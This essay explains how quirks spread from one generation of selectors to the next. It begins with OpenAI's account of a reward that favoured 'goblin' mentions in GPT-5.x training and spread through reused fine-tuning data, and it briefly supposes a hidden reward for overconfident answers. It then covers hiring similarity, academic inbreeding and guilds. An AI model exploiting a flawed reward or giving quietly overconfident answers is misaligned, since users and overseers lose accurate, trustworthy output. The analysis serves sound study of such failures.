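The best-documented quirk to grow from one product to the next is the frequent mention of goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

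The numbers didn't seem alarming, and the habit continued. With GPT-5.4, both users and employees noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI found that most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

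The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explained some of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned a goblin or gremlin. In the terms used earlier, this was a quirk of the judge, although OpenAI doesn't say whether an AI model produced the scores.

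The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in answers under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them.

The habit also entered the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The search also showed that the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reward had made the tic words common, and a later model was now learning them by imitation.

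OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins, which suppresses the tendency without removing it from the weights.

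OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two possible causes of the habit's return. The old reward may still have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, which would have strengthened the habit directly (a higher s), or the reused answers may have carried it over (a higher r). The reward is the more likely source of growth, because imitation alone rarely strengthened a trait in Roe and colleagues' experiments. Imitation could still have maintained the habit after the reward was no longer active.

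People caught the goblins at nearly every stage. Users complained, a researcher remembered an odd word, and employees noticed the problem when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI notes that it didn't show up as a drop in a test score or a spike in a training measure. Even though the word was conspicuous, about four months passed between the first check and the retirement of the Nerdy personality.

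A less visible habit could have lasted much longer. If the reward had slightly favoured overconfident answers, few users would have complained, because each answer would have looked normal. The investigators would have had no word to search for, and no simple filter could have removed the affected examples from GPT-5.5's training data.

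## Whether people who hire choose people like themselves

People hired today will do some of the hiring later, much as a student model can become the next judge. If interviewers favour people like themselves, that preference could last long after the first interviewers retire.

Sociologists call the tendency to hire people like oneself homosocial reproduction, a term from Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), a study of a large American company. Kanter argues that it is hard to tell how well a manager is doing, since results may take years to appear and depend on many other people. People who appoint managers therefore look for someone they can trust, and they find it easiest to trust people with a background like their own. If nearly all the managers are men, they keep choosing men, even if none of them thinks women are less able. If Kanter is right, the preference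 should be weakest in jobs where performance is easy to measure.

In *Race, Gender, and Workplace Power* (2004), Elliott and Smith found that most groups of American workers, not only white men, gained authority under superiors of their own race and sex. White men had more opportunity to do so because they had many such superiors and other groups had few.

In a hypothetical example, two groups supply equal numbers of equally good applicants, and every manager picks someone from their own group 70% of the time. If 80% of managers belong to group A, 62% of the people they appoint will also belong to it (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). When those people take over the hiring, group A's share falls to 55%, then to 52%, and continues towards 50%. So a moderate preference that is equally strong in both groups gives the majority an advantage that fades over time. A lasting imbalance requires a stronger preference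 or some other cause.

### How similarity enters an interview

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired graduates for top American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. Rivera originally set out to study gender, but changed the subject after noticing that interviewers often judged candidates by how similar their hobbies, experiences and manner were to the interviewers' own or their colleagues'.

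Similarity affected hiring decisions in three ways. First, firms officially told interviewers to assess "fit", which in practice meant how candidates spent their free time more than how they worked. About four fifths of interviewers used some version of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. The firms hoped that people who fitted in would stay longer, since most new employees left within four years. A recruiter at a self-described "rough and tumble" law firm rejected an invented applicant who played lacrosse and squash, while a recruiter at an upper-class investment bank chose the same applicant.

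Interviewers also understood and valued experiences they had in common with candidates. A banker who had been to Yale knew that a candidate's unusual Yale degree was demanding, which an outsider might have missed. Such knowledge is useful, but interviewers also treated their own careers as evidence of what it takes to succeed. Those who had earned high grades thought grades mattered, and those with poor grades discounted them. A former college athlete ranked the two athletes among Rivera's invented applicants above others who had better grades, more prestigious degrees and relevant work experience.

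The third way similarity affected hiring was by exciting the interviewer. A candidate usually needed one interviewer to argue for them when the hiring committee met, and a shared enthusiasm such as marathon running could lead an interviewer to do so. Excitement could also lower an interviewer's standards. One banker admitted to skipping the numerical questions when an interview was going well, to avoid seeing the candidate fail.

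Of the 120 interviewees, 117 used similarity in the first way, and at least 94 used it in each of the others. Fit was the top criterion for 30 of the 40 interviewers in law firms, 26 of the 40 in banks and 16 of the 40 in consulting. The better the interview tested ability, the less fit counted, as Kanter's explanation predicts. Law firms relied on conversation alone, banks asked a few basic financial questions, and consulting firms gave candidates a business problem to solve. If fit were mainly a matter of social skill, it should have counted most in consulting, because new consultants do the most work with clients and colleagues. Fit still mattered a good deal in consulting, where one manager passed a candidate with a weak solution because he would "quickly become everyone's best friend".

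At the firm Rivera observed, women and ethnic minorities had higher hiring rates than men and white applicants, so the preference for this kind of similarity was not simply a cover for race or sex. Recruiters wanted visible diversity along with a shared personality. One recruiter at a law firm proudly recalled a summer recruit saying that everyone in the new group was "the same kind of people". An organisation that counted only race and sex could therefore miss much of the similarity its interviewers were selecting for.

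The study can't show whether the firms missed out on better employees by hiring this way. Applicants had already passed a screen for grades and prestigious universities, so interviewers may have been choosing among people who would all have done the job well. The study also doesn't follow the new employees until they become interviewers themselves, though one case suggests that an unusual interviewer can pass on unusual traits too. A soft-spoken banker who felt out of place among confident colleagues had fought for only one candidate in his career, a shy one, who got the job.

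### When a lottery picks the evaluators

In a company, a candidate who resembles the person hiring may also be a better candidate. National competitions for university posts in Spain and Italy make it easier to isolate the effect of similarity, because a lottery picked the evaluators from a pool of eligible professors. Two equally good candidates could therefore face different kinds of committee.

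*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) used data on about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators from Italy and Spain, where a lottery chose committee members. Having more women on a committee raised neither the number nor the quality of the women who qualified. If evaluators favoured their own sex, female candidates should have done better with these committees. Individual votes in Italy showed that female evaluators were not significantly more favourable to female candidates, and that male evaluators became less favourable to them once a woman joined the committee.

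Professional ties had a much clearer effect. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015), Zinovyeva and Bagues found that Spanish candidates did far better when the lottery gave them an evaluator they had worked with, such as a coauthor or their doctoral supervisor. Bias seemed to explain most of the advantage from close ties, while evaluators with looser ties seemed to have useful information about the candidate. (Close ties are also what a university has with its own graduates.)

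Similar research interests may help as well. In *Research Similarity and Women in Academia*, Bello, Casarico and Nozza compared the publications of candidates for junior economics posts in Italy with those of their evaluators. Candidates whose work was closer to the evaluators' were more likely to get the post. This is weaker evidence than the lottery studies, because a department that wants a labour economist may appoint labour economists to the committee and then hire one for good reasons.

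*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers favoured projects in their own area, but they were also better at telling good ones from bad. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding every reviewer with a related interest could have made funding decisions worse.

Similarity can even count against a candidate. *Glass Floors and Glass Ceilings* (Rivera and Owens, 2021) found that being interviewed by someone of the same sex hurt the strongest women. A review cited in Rivera's earlier paper found that matching interviewers and applicants by sex or race sometimes had a positive effect, sometimes a negative one, and sometimes none. The evidence that evaluators favour their own sex is much less consistent than the evidence that they favour people they know or people whose experience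 and work resemble their own.

### Fair evaluators and a lasting imbalance

These studies each cover a single round of selection. In *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent*, Siniscalchi and Veronesi (2026) mathematically model many rounds in a profession where the people accepted in one period evaluate newcomers in the next. They had academic economics in mind, where the share of women among assistant professors at the top 20 American departments has stayed near 24% since 1994, apart from a small rise to 28% in 2024.

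The model has two groups, M and F, with equal numbers of newcomers and equal talent. Each newcomer has a type, or style of research. Some types are slightly more common in group M, and each of those has an equally productive counterpart that is slightly more common in group F. A newcomer who produces sound work goes to a randomly chosen evaluator, who doesn't know the newcomer's group. Evaluators have self-image bias, a tendency to overvalue their own strengths when judging others. The model uses a strict form of this bias, in which evaluators accept only work of their own type. Each accepted newcomer replaces a random member of the profession and becomes an evaluator.

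The number accepted from each group is then, for every type,

accepted = chance of sound work × share of evaluators of that type × share of the group's newcomers of that type

Suppose there are only two types, theorists and empiricists, everyone's work is sound, and evaluators accept only their own type. Theorists make up 60% of group M's newcomers and 40% of group F's. The first evaluators have the same mix as group M. Of 100 newcomers from M, they accept 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52. Of 100 from F, they accept 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.4 = 48. M newcomers do better because they are more likely, on average, to meet an evaluator of their own type, even though no evaluator treats the two groups differently.

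Those 100 accepted newcomers are 60 theorists and 40 empiricists, the same mix as the evaluators who chose them. Every later generation of evaluators therefore makes the same choices. In the formula used for AI models, the surplus of theorists has an r of exactly 1, meaning it neither grows nor fades. If evaluators judged only whether the work was sound, half of those accepted would come from each group, and the profession would become balanced whatever its starting mix.

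The imbalance is small in this example because the groups are nearly alike. It grows quickly as they differ more:

| Theorists among M newcomers (F is the reverse) | Accepted from 100 M | Accepted from 100 F |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 52 | 48 |
| 75% | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 82 | 18 |

The model also predicts a loss of talent. In the 60% case, the evaluators accept 24 theorists and 24 empiricists from group F, although most of its newcomers are empiricists. In the 90% case, they accept 9 of each, although empiricists outnumber theorists nine to one. The accepted members of group F are disproportionately those who resemble group M.

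### How small differences add up

Real differences between male and female researchers are closer to the 60% case than to the 90% case. Siniscalchi and Veronesi get a large imbalance from small differences by giving each researcher ten traits instead of one. The traits are things like mathematical sophistication or a knack for finding good questions. Five are more common in group M and five in group F, at 57.4% against 42.6%, a gap psychologists would call small.

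An evaluator who insists on a match in all ten traits multiplies these gaps together. The combination most typical of group M, which has its five favoured traits and lacks the other five, occurs in 0.574¹⁰, or about 0.39%, of M newcomers and about 0.02% of F newcomers. The groups therefore differ by a factor of 20 on the whole combination, compared with 1.35 on any one trait.

With ten traits there are 1,024 types, and they no longer keep a constant balance. For each one,

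growth in share per period = 1 + q − average q

where q is the type's chance of producing sound work multiplied by how common it is among newcomers of both groups together. The type with the highest q eventually takes over, and types tied for the highest keep the proportions they started with. In the researchers' version, two types tie for first place, the most typical of group M and the most typical of group F. All the others die out. When group F starts with 10% of the profession, it ends up with around 20%. If the first evaluators instead have exactly group M's mix of types, it ends up with 9%. The starting point thus has a permanent effect.

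The researchers who die out include the best ones. Someone with all ten traits always produces sound work, while the two surviving types do so 45% of the time. But people with all ten traits are rarer, and their q is 0.175%, just below the survivors' 0.183%. The margin is so narrow that the result depends on the number of traits, which is debatable. With eight traits instead of ten, and everything else the same, the best type wins and the groups end up equal. Siniscalchi and Veronesi argue that ten is cautious because referees consider many qualities. That may be true, but nobody has measured how many of those qualities a referee treats as essential.

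How strictly evaluators require a match matters even more. In the example of theorists and empiricists, if evaluators accept the other type's work a tenth as often as their own type's, the surplus of theorists shrinks by about 18% per generation, from 10 points to just over 1 after ten generations. The paper's appendix reports the same effect in the full model. If evaluators tolerate a difference in just one of the ten traits, the groups reach balance, because each type accepts types that differ from it by one trait, and those types do the same. The researchers found no settings that prevented this, as long as every combination of traits was possible.

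Removing a fifth of the types at random, which breaks some of the chains between neighbours, brings the imbalance back. So does adding a cost to apply. In the version with eight traits, which otherwise ends in balance, a cost equal to 0.4% of the reward for success is enough to stop people of the best type from applying at the start, because too few evaluators are of that type. People who expect rejection don't apply, so the evaluators never see the work they would have undervalued, and Group F's share falls to about 8%.

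### How well the model fits economics

Self-image bias has support outside the model. Siniscalchi and Veronesi cite an experiment in which people who were told they had succeeded at a task came to see their own qualities as more closely linked to what success requires. The interviewers Rivera studied reasoned the same way about grades and sport.

The model also reproduces several facts about women in economics. Women hold over 40% of junior research posts at universities without a doctoral programme, just over 30% at those with one, and 25% in the top 20 departments. Their share of teaching staff is between 34% and 38% in all three groups. This pattern fits a problem in how referees judge research, since their judgment matters most in top departments and hardly at all for teaching posts. Women's share is only around 25% even in the Nordic countries, which are more equal in other respects.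 Papers by women also receive about 20% more citations than papers by men that referees rated equally, which suggests that referees hold women to a higher standard. In the model, accepted members of group F are likewise better on average.

But other explanations, such as stereotypes about women or the demands of a research career, could produce many of the same patterns. The numbers for the ten traits come from studies of personality, not research style, and the traits are assumed to be independent of one another. The main simulation also gets some things wrong. Group F's share rises and then falls back, which hasn't happened in economics, and only two kinds of research survive. The model is best read as proof that a lasting imbalance can arise without prejudice against a group, not as an estimate of how much of the real imbalance arose that way.

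### Mentoring, quotas and new evaluators

In the model, mentoring raises group F's share of researchers, but it does so by making people more alike. Each newcomer meets a random established researcher and can adopt that person's type, which is harder the more their types differ. At first nobody does. Once the type most typical of group M becomes common enough, many newcomers from both groups choose to copy it, and it takes over almost at once. Group F's share stays below half because its members start further from that type and find it harder to copy. If copying were easy enough for everyone, the groups would become equal. In either case, the traits more typical of group F disappear, a loss that a profession would miss if it measured only the balance between groups.

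The equations in the June 2026 version of the paper can be used to calculate what a simple quota would do in the example of theorists and empiricists, though the paper itself doesn't analyse affirmative action. Suppose the profession must take equal numbers from both groups, and the existing evaluators still choose whom to take. The groups are balanced immediately, but the mix of theorists and empiricists hardly changes, because the evaluators pick the members of group F who resemble them. Theorists fall from 60% to 59.6% in the first generation and still make up about 57% after ten. If the quota ended then, most of the original imbalance between the groups would return. A quota works faster where the groups differ more. In the 90% case, theorists fall to 74% after one generation and 60% after two.

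Evaluators might also sincerely oppose such a quota. In the 60% case, they see merit in 52% of group M's work and 48% of group F's, so taking equal numbers looks to them like lowering the standard, even though the two groups' work is equally good.

Siniscalchi and Veronesi would rather change how evaluation works. They propose strict guidelines that limit how many aspects of a paper referees consider, since the imbalance depends on small differences multiplying across many traits. More radically, they propose letting newcomers help evaluate candidates before the profession has selected them. If the evaluators in the example were a random sample of all newcomers, half would be theorists and half empiricists, and they would accept 50 people from each group in the first generation. This works because earlier evaluators no longer choose the later ones.

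## What happens to universities that hire their own graduates

When a university hires its own doctoral graduates, its existing staff have more influence than the evaluators in that model, because they have trained some of the candidates they choose among, and the people they appoint will train the next ones. Critics call this academic inbreeding. In 1908 Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, wrote that it was natural to recruit chiefly from one's own graduates, because the people making appointments knew them well, but that "breeding in and in has grave dangers".

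In Europe and North America, an academic usually counts as home-grown if they work at the university where they earned their doctorate. In Japan and South Korea, earlier degrees also count. Many researchers distinguish people who never left from the "silver-corded", who worked elsewhere and then returned. Some cases are hard to classify because the two institutions are closely linked. French records for 2017 to 2024 show two home-grown appointments in pure mathematics, but both people had moved between separate institutions in the same group of universities.

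### How common it is

*Academic inbreeding* (Godechot, Issiakou and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 8,000 appointments of assistant professors in France and reviews the history of universities hiring their own graduates. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers almost 300,000 American academics and cites figures for three other countries. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* (Lievers, Goggins and Arsenault, 2026) counts the staff of 38 Canadian programmes.

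| Country | Group | Home-grown share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1932 | Academics | 34% |
| United States, 2011–2020 | Staff with tenure or on track for it | 9.1% |
| Canada, 2024 | Mechanical engineering staff | 17.5% |
| France, 2017–2024 | New assistant professors | 18% |
| Russia | Academics | 36% |
| South Africa | Academics | 67% |
| Portugal | Academics | 73% |

These shares are only roughly comparable, because some cover new appointments and others cover all current staff. A raw share is also a poor measure of how strongly a university favours its own graduates. At both Sorbonne University and the University of Valenciennes, 32% of new assistant professors were graduates of the university that hired them. But Sorbonne graduates made up 7% of the potential candidates for posts there, compared with only 0.9% for Valenciennes graduates at Valenciennes.

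Godechot and colleagues therefore compare the odds of success:

odds ratio = (home-grown candidates hired / not hired) / (outside candidates hired / not hired)

Everyone with a recent qualification in the subject counts as a candidate, whether or not they applied. Where there were both home-grown and outside candidates, the home-grown ones succeeded in 1,413 of 132,281 cases (about 1.07%) and the outsiders in 5,540 of about 5 million (0.11%), an odds ratio of 9.7. Adjusted for the number of candidates at each post, the ratio is 6 at the Sorbonne and 51 at Valenciennes.

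Universities may hire their own graduates for reasons other than favouritism. The average French doctoral graduate is 32 and may have a family who would rather not move, and a department knows more about its own graduates' work than about a stranger's. When Godechot and colleagues took account of whether a candidate had trained in the same urban area as the post, the home-grown advantage fell from about 12 to 5. Some of the remaining advantage seems defensive, since universities whose graduates did badly elsewhere tended to favour their own more, though the link was weak. If each university protects its graduates because the others do, the practice can continue even where nobody thinks it is a good idea.

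### The gap in Mexico

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *Navel Gazing* (Horta, Veloso and Grediaga, 2010). According to Science 2.0, a science news site, the study covered 414 academics at 14 Mexican institutions between 1999 and 2002, in subjects from farming to engineering. Academics who worked at the university that trained them published about 15% fewer peer-reviewed papers than their colleagues. The gap appeared in every group of subjects except education and the humanities, and that exception remains unexplained.

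Horta, Veloso and Grediaga argue that home-grown academics had lower output mainly because they dealt more with people at their own institution and less with the rest of the scientific world. But these academics also did a disproportionate share of the teaching and outreach, which gave their colleagues more time for research.

The two explanations have different consequences. Suppose a department of ten people publishes 20 papers a year, two each. If five home-grown members take on extra teaching, they might publish 1.84 papers each while the other five, who now teach less, publish 2.16. The home-grown members are 15% behind, but the department still publishes 20 papers, and replacing them with outsiders who did the same teaching would not change that total. If narrow contacts cause the gap, replacing the home-grown members with outsiders would raise it.

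*Navel Gazing* presents evidence for both. A few home-grown academics can raise their colleagues' output, but where they dominate, even the outsiders publish less. The second finding is more worrying because a simple division of labour would not produce it. The workload explanation also has some support outside Mexico. Panova and Slepykh (2025), in *Academic Inbreeding and Publication Activity Among Teachers and Researchers*, found that among highly productive Russian academics who focused on research, the home-grown ones had more teaching and administration to do.

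### Why other studies disagree

If academics hired by the university that trained them publish less than outsiders, part of that gap may exist on the day they start work. If a committee expects ten papers from an outsider but accepts eight from its own graduate, the graduate starts 20% behind, before staying at the same university can have had any effect. Morichika and Shibayama (2015), in *Impact of inbreeding on scientific productivity*, followed academics' careers in detail in one department of a Japanese university and found signs of this. People working in the department that had trained them were less productive, and hiring on grounds other than merit seemed to explain part of the difference.

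Morichika and Shibayama found that the effect of hiring home-grown academics depended on whether "home-grown" meant from the same university, the same department or the same laboratory. Laboratories with a larger proportion of their own graduates were less productive. Home-grown academics also changed research subject less often, which Morichika and Shibayama suggest could be a sign of caution. How often academics change subject is a closer measure of an inherited outlook than how many papers they publish, though the finding comes from a single department.

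In one Russian study, by contrast, home-grown scientists published more than those who moved. In *The impact of academic inbreeding on early-career researchers’ productivity*, Slepykh started with 2,102 people who defended doctoral theses in mathematics or natural science in 2012, and kept the 871 who were still publishing in international journals in 2018–2020, of whom 62% were home-grown. To make the two groups more alike in field, location and earlier publications, Slepykh gave extra weight to people who had stayed or moved when their early careers made that unlikely. Over eight years, home-grown scientists published about three more papers than those who moved, compared with an average of about 15, but their papers weren't clearly better cited.

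Slepykh attributes this to the disruption of moving. Scientists published less in the year before they appeared at a new institution, and half of them changed field, which was associated with about 15% fewer papers. But changing field can explain very little, because 44% of the home-grown scientists also did so. The dip before a move is also partly an artifact of dating each move by the first paper with a new address. If someone moves and then publishes nothing for a year, that year appears to come before the move.

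A later paper, Slepykh's *Academic inbreeding and productivity of STEM early career researchers in different environments* (2025), reversed part of the result using a larger sample of 1,132. At prestigious institutions, home-grown scientists published as much as those who had moved, but at ordinary universities and in big cities they published less. *Staying Home or Venturing Out*, a summary from Slepykh's own institute, the HSE Institute of Education, adds that the disadvantage largely disappears among the most prolific researchers.

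The choice of sample could therefore reverse the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 of 100 home-grown scientists publish 20 international papers each and the other 40 publish none. Of 100 movers, 90 publish 16 each and 10 publish none. The home-grown scientists average 12 papers and the movers average 14.4. But if a study included only people who are still publishing, the averages would be 20 and 16, and staying would appear to help.

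Local job markets affect who stays. In a city with many institutions, a good scientist can find another post, so those who stay may include more people whom nobody else wanted. In a remote region, both good and bad scientists have few alternatives. This fits the results in the earlier Russian paper, where home-grown scientists outside the central regions published about six more papers than movers, while in the central regions there was no clear difference. Prestige has a similar effect, since leaving a top university usually means going to a worse one.

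The results depend on how output is measured as well as on the sample. Alipova, Litvinova and colleagues (2018), in *Inbreds and Non-Inbreds Among Russian Academics*, found no clear difference in recent publications in two surveys of university staff. Recent output was also similar among 279 leading mathematicians. Over their whole careers, however, outsiders had 42% more citations per paper than those who had never left, and a 53% higher h-index (the largest number h for which someone has h papers with at least h citations each). The researchers suspect that the harm of staying accumulates. Another possible explanation is that the best mathematicians received and accepted offers from elsewhere.

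Alipova and colleagues cite a study of Russian economists in which those working at the university where they had studied published about as much as the others, but more often in their own university's journals. A simple count of papers would show little difference between the two groups, although the first group's work had faced less outside review.

*The Academic Inbreeding Controversy* (2022) covers over 79,000 researchers in Brazil, far more than any of the other studies. It found that academics who worked where they had trained published more of every type of work except books. The most productive of them had spent time elsewhere during their doctorate or as visiting scholars. Perhaps a stay at another institution provides the outside contacts that the Mexican academics lacked, without requiring a change of job. But more ambitious researchers may also be more likely to arrange such a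 stay.

The results of research on university leaders also depend on what is measured. Times Higher Education's *Research output dips at universities with ‘home-grown’ presidents* (2025) describes a study of 310 presidencies at 90 Italian universities. Under home-grown presidents, universities produced 7.5% fewer publications per academic each year, but their student numbers grew 36% more. Universities that focus most on teaching may be more likely to choose such presidents, so the presidents may not have caused either difference.

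These studies support the claim that self-hiring does the most harm when a university could have hired someone better and chose not to. They don't support a general penalty of 15% or any other size.

### Concentration without self-hiring

Even when a country's universities rarely hire their own graduates, its academics can still come from very few places. In a country with ten universities, for example, only A and B might train doctoral students. If A hires only B's graduates, B hires only A's, and the other eight hire from both, then no university employs its own graduates, but every academic in the country trained at A or B.

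The United States has a milder version of this pattern. Wapman and colleagues examined 107 fields at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. They found that 20.4% of universities had trained 80% of the American-trained staff, and five universities had trained about one in eight. Self-hiring was low, but it still ranged from 1.1 times the rate expected by chance in theatre to 29 times in nursing.

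Hiring is most concentrated among the top-ranked schools. According to *A systematic exclusion induced by institutional ranking in engineering faculty hiring*, the 20 highest-ranked American engineering schools drew 74% of their staff from within that group, while schools ranked 81st to 100th drew 39% of theirs from it. In Canadian mechanical engineering, which has more self-hiring, Lievers and colleagues found that 22% of institutions had trained 78% of the staff.

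In the United States, the share of academics trained at a few universities seems to be holding steady. Wapman and colleagues found that new academics came from a wider range of universities than existing academics did. But people from universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year, so overall inequality barely changed over the decade. Academics employed by the university that trained them also left their posts at 1.2 times the rate of others, for reasons that aren't clear.

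### Effects over several academic generations

None of these studies tracks an outlook or an error from teachers to their students and then to the next generation of students. Most compare people at a single point in time, and the longest cover a single career. They also count papers and citations, which can't show whether a department's graduates repeat their teachers' mistakes. A department could publish a great deal while everyone in it relied on the same faulty method.

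Self-hiring rates indicate where such an effect could build up. In Portugal, 73% of academics are home-grown. If that rate is the same in every generation and for every supervisor, 39% of academics (0.73³) are home-grown and had a home-grown supervisor who was also trained by one. At the American rate of 9.1%, the figure is below 0.1%. A study of long, isolated lines of supervision would have plenty of cases in Portugal and hardly any in the United States.

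Most studies that look across generations use models. *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) explores a feedback loop in which a department gains prestige when its graduates are hired, which helps its later graduates find posts. The researchers compared their models with real appointments in business, computer science and history, where 86% to 91% of hires moved from a higher-ranked department to a lower-ranked one. The models can explain how a hierarchy lasts, but they don't track what its members believe.

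In the United States, the rate of self-hiring fell from 34% in 1932 to 16% in an estimate from the 1960s, and it is even lower today. Most American departments now avoid appointing their own graduates, although no formal rule forbids it.

### What rules against self-hiring achieved

French mathematicians provide the clearest test. In the 1970s and 1980s, by a rough estimate, a university's own graduates were about 17 times as likely as outsiders to be appointed. In the early 2000s, French mathematicians agreed not to appoint their own former doctoral students, and by 2005 the practice had nearly disappeared. Of 149 appointments in pure mathematics between 2017 and 2024, only two might count as hiring a former student, when chance alone would have produced about four.

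The norm is weaker in applied mathematics, where home-grown candidates are still about three times as likely as outsiders to be hired. Mathematics departments also still promote some of their own assistant professors to full professorships, though these promotions made up only 10% of such appointments between 2009 and 2013, compared with 48% across all subjects.

A gentler measure in France had a smaller effect. In 2008 the government raised the proportion of outside members on hiring committees from a third to a half. The share of new assistant professors who were their university's own graduates fell from 27% to 21% within two years, then stopped falling. It had been 32% in 2002, so the reform probably sped up an existing decline. In Japan, rates have stayed high at most research universities through several reforms. *Academic inbreeding*, by Horta, Sato and Yonezawa, studies the reasons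 for the practice there.

Godechot and colleagues would like a general ban in France, but admit that it might require changing the constitution, because it could count as discrimination in civil service recruitment. Opponents argue that a ban would hurt women, who may find it harder to move their families, but in the French data women were no more likely than men to benefit from being home-grown. A ban would still leave committees free to favour coauthors and other contacts, as evaluators in Spain did.

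Most such rules let graduates return once they have held a post elsewhere. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Alipova and colleagues cite one American study in which only academics who had never left published less, and another in which those who had returned also published less. In their own sample of Russian mathematicians, academics who had returned were not clearly better cited than those who had stayed.

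We don't know whether the French ban improved mathematics. Godechot and colleagues see no reason to think it did harm, but they didn't compare the publications of the people hired before and after it.

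## How guilds chose and trained their successors

A craft guild was an association of people in one trade, usually in one town, with the exclusive legal right to practise that trade there. Guilds were common in Europe from the Middle Ages until the nineteenth century. Their full members, the masters, trained newcomers, decided which of them qualified for admission, and eventually gave way to them. This makes guilds the closest human parallel to an AI model that both trains and grades its successor.

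### From apprentice to master

Training began with a contract between a master and a boy's parents. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) describes how apprenticeships usually worked. They lasted three or four years in much of continental Europe, while English law set seven. Parents often paid a fee, and the boy's labour covered the rest. Apprentices started by cleaning the shop and making deliveries. They learned mostly by watching, which one historian calls "stealing with their eyes", so a master could pass on a habit without putting it into words.

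A trained apprentice became a journeyman, who worked for wages in other masters' shops, often in other towns. To become a master, he usually had to hold town citizenship and pay the guild a fee. Many guilds also required a masterpiece, a sample of work for the masters to examine. Even then, members could reject him because they didn't like him. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie, 2020) cites a journeyman, Wolfgang Vincentz, who extended his travels in 1553 because he didn't know which masters in Breslau would oppose him.

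The examination didn't guarantee that a candidate's skill would be judged. *Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Franz Strickner, a stonemason from a small town who had taken over a dead master's workshop in Vienna. In 1757 he complained to the city council that the guild refused to examine his masterpiece. The guild preferred a local master's son, whose father had already tried to get the workshop for him. The records don't show who won.

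### The case that guilds protected their members

Sheilagh Ogilvie, an economic historian, argues that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members at other people's expense. Most of the figures here come from Ogilvie's 2019 book *The European Guilds*. In a sample of 1,102 guilds, becoming a master cost an average of 276 days of a labourer's wages. In another sample, masters' sons paid 43% of what other local applicants paid. Citizenship was another obstacle. Fewer than 39% of urban householders had it, and Berne rejected more than 40% of applications between 1584 and 1614. Fewer than 1% of guilds let women become masters.

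Masters could charge more by keeping newcomers out. When Coburg forced its cartwrights and plough-smiths to join guilds in 1618, the prices of carts and ploughs rose at once. Guild prices were 47% above the competitive level across all the comparisons Ogilvie could find. Guilds also often banned new methods that might help one member take customers from the others.

*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) argues that rulers enforced guilds' privileges in return for a share of the profits. If that is right, the guilds' survival for centuries is not evidence that they trained people well. Ogilvie's *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* makes this point against historians who treat long survival as a sign of efficiency.

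Guilds were strongest in Germany, Spain, Scandinavia and Austria, where economies grew slowly, and weakest in England and the Low Countries, which grew fast. Ogilvie acknowledges that the slow-growing countries had other problems, such as rapacious landlords. A study of 85 cities gives better evidence because it compares successful guild revolts with failed ones. Where guilds won seats on the town council, the population grew more slowly afterwards, while failed revolts had no effect. But guilds with political power may have kept migrants out, so this doesn't show that they held back technical progress.

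### The case that guilds spread skill

Epstein (1998) argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds arose and survived because they solved a problem with training. Suppose an apprentice costs his master 10 coins a year more than he earns for the first two years, and then earns 10 a year more than he costs for three. If he stays for all five years, the master gains 10. If a rival hires him away after two, the master loses 20, and a master who expects this won't train anyone. Guilds could punish both the runaway and the rival. They also protected apprentices, for example by finding a new master for a boy whose master had died.

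Epstein also doubts that guilds could have stopped innovation if they had wanted to. Inspectors saw only the finished product, so a master who found a better method could use it unnoticed. Inspections were also rare. The London coopers' guild visited at most 30 workshops every three months in a city of nearly half a million people. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master craftsmen belonged to a guild.

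Some trades made large gains under guild control. By one estimate, output per worker in high-quality woollens rose about 240% between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries. That is only about 0.3% a year, but it rules out the idea that guilds stopped techniques from improving. It doesn't show that guilds caused the gains, which might have been larger without them.

The claim about training has a weakness too. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, agrees that masters and apprentices had reasons to cheat each other, but finds little evidence that guilds prevented it. In the late seventeenth century, many London apprentices left their masters before their terms ended. According to *the trouble with guilds*, a forum summary of the dispute, guilds in the worsted cloth industry of Württemberg, in southern Germany, limited apprentice numbers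 from 1611, and the number of masters rose only because masters' sons joined. In Yorkshire, which had no such limits, worsted makers increasingly ignored formal apprenticeship.

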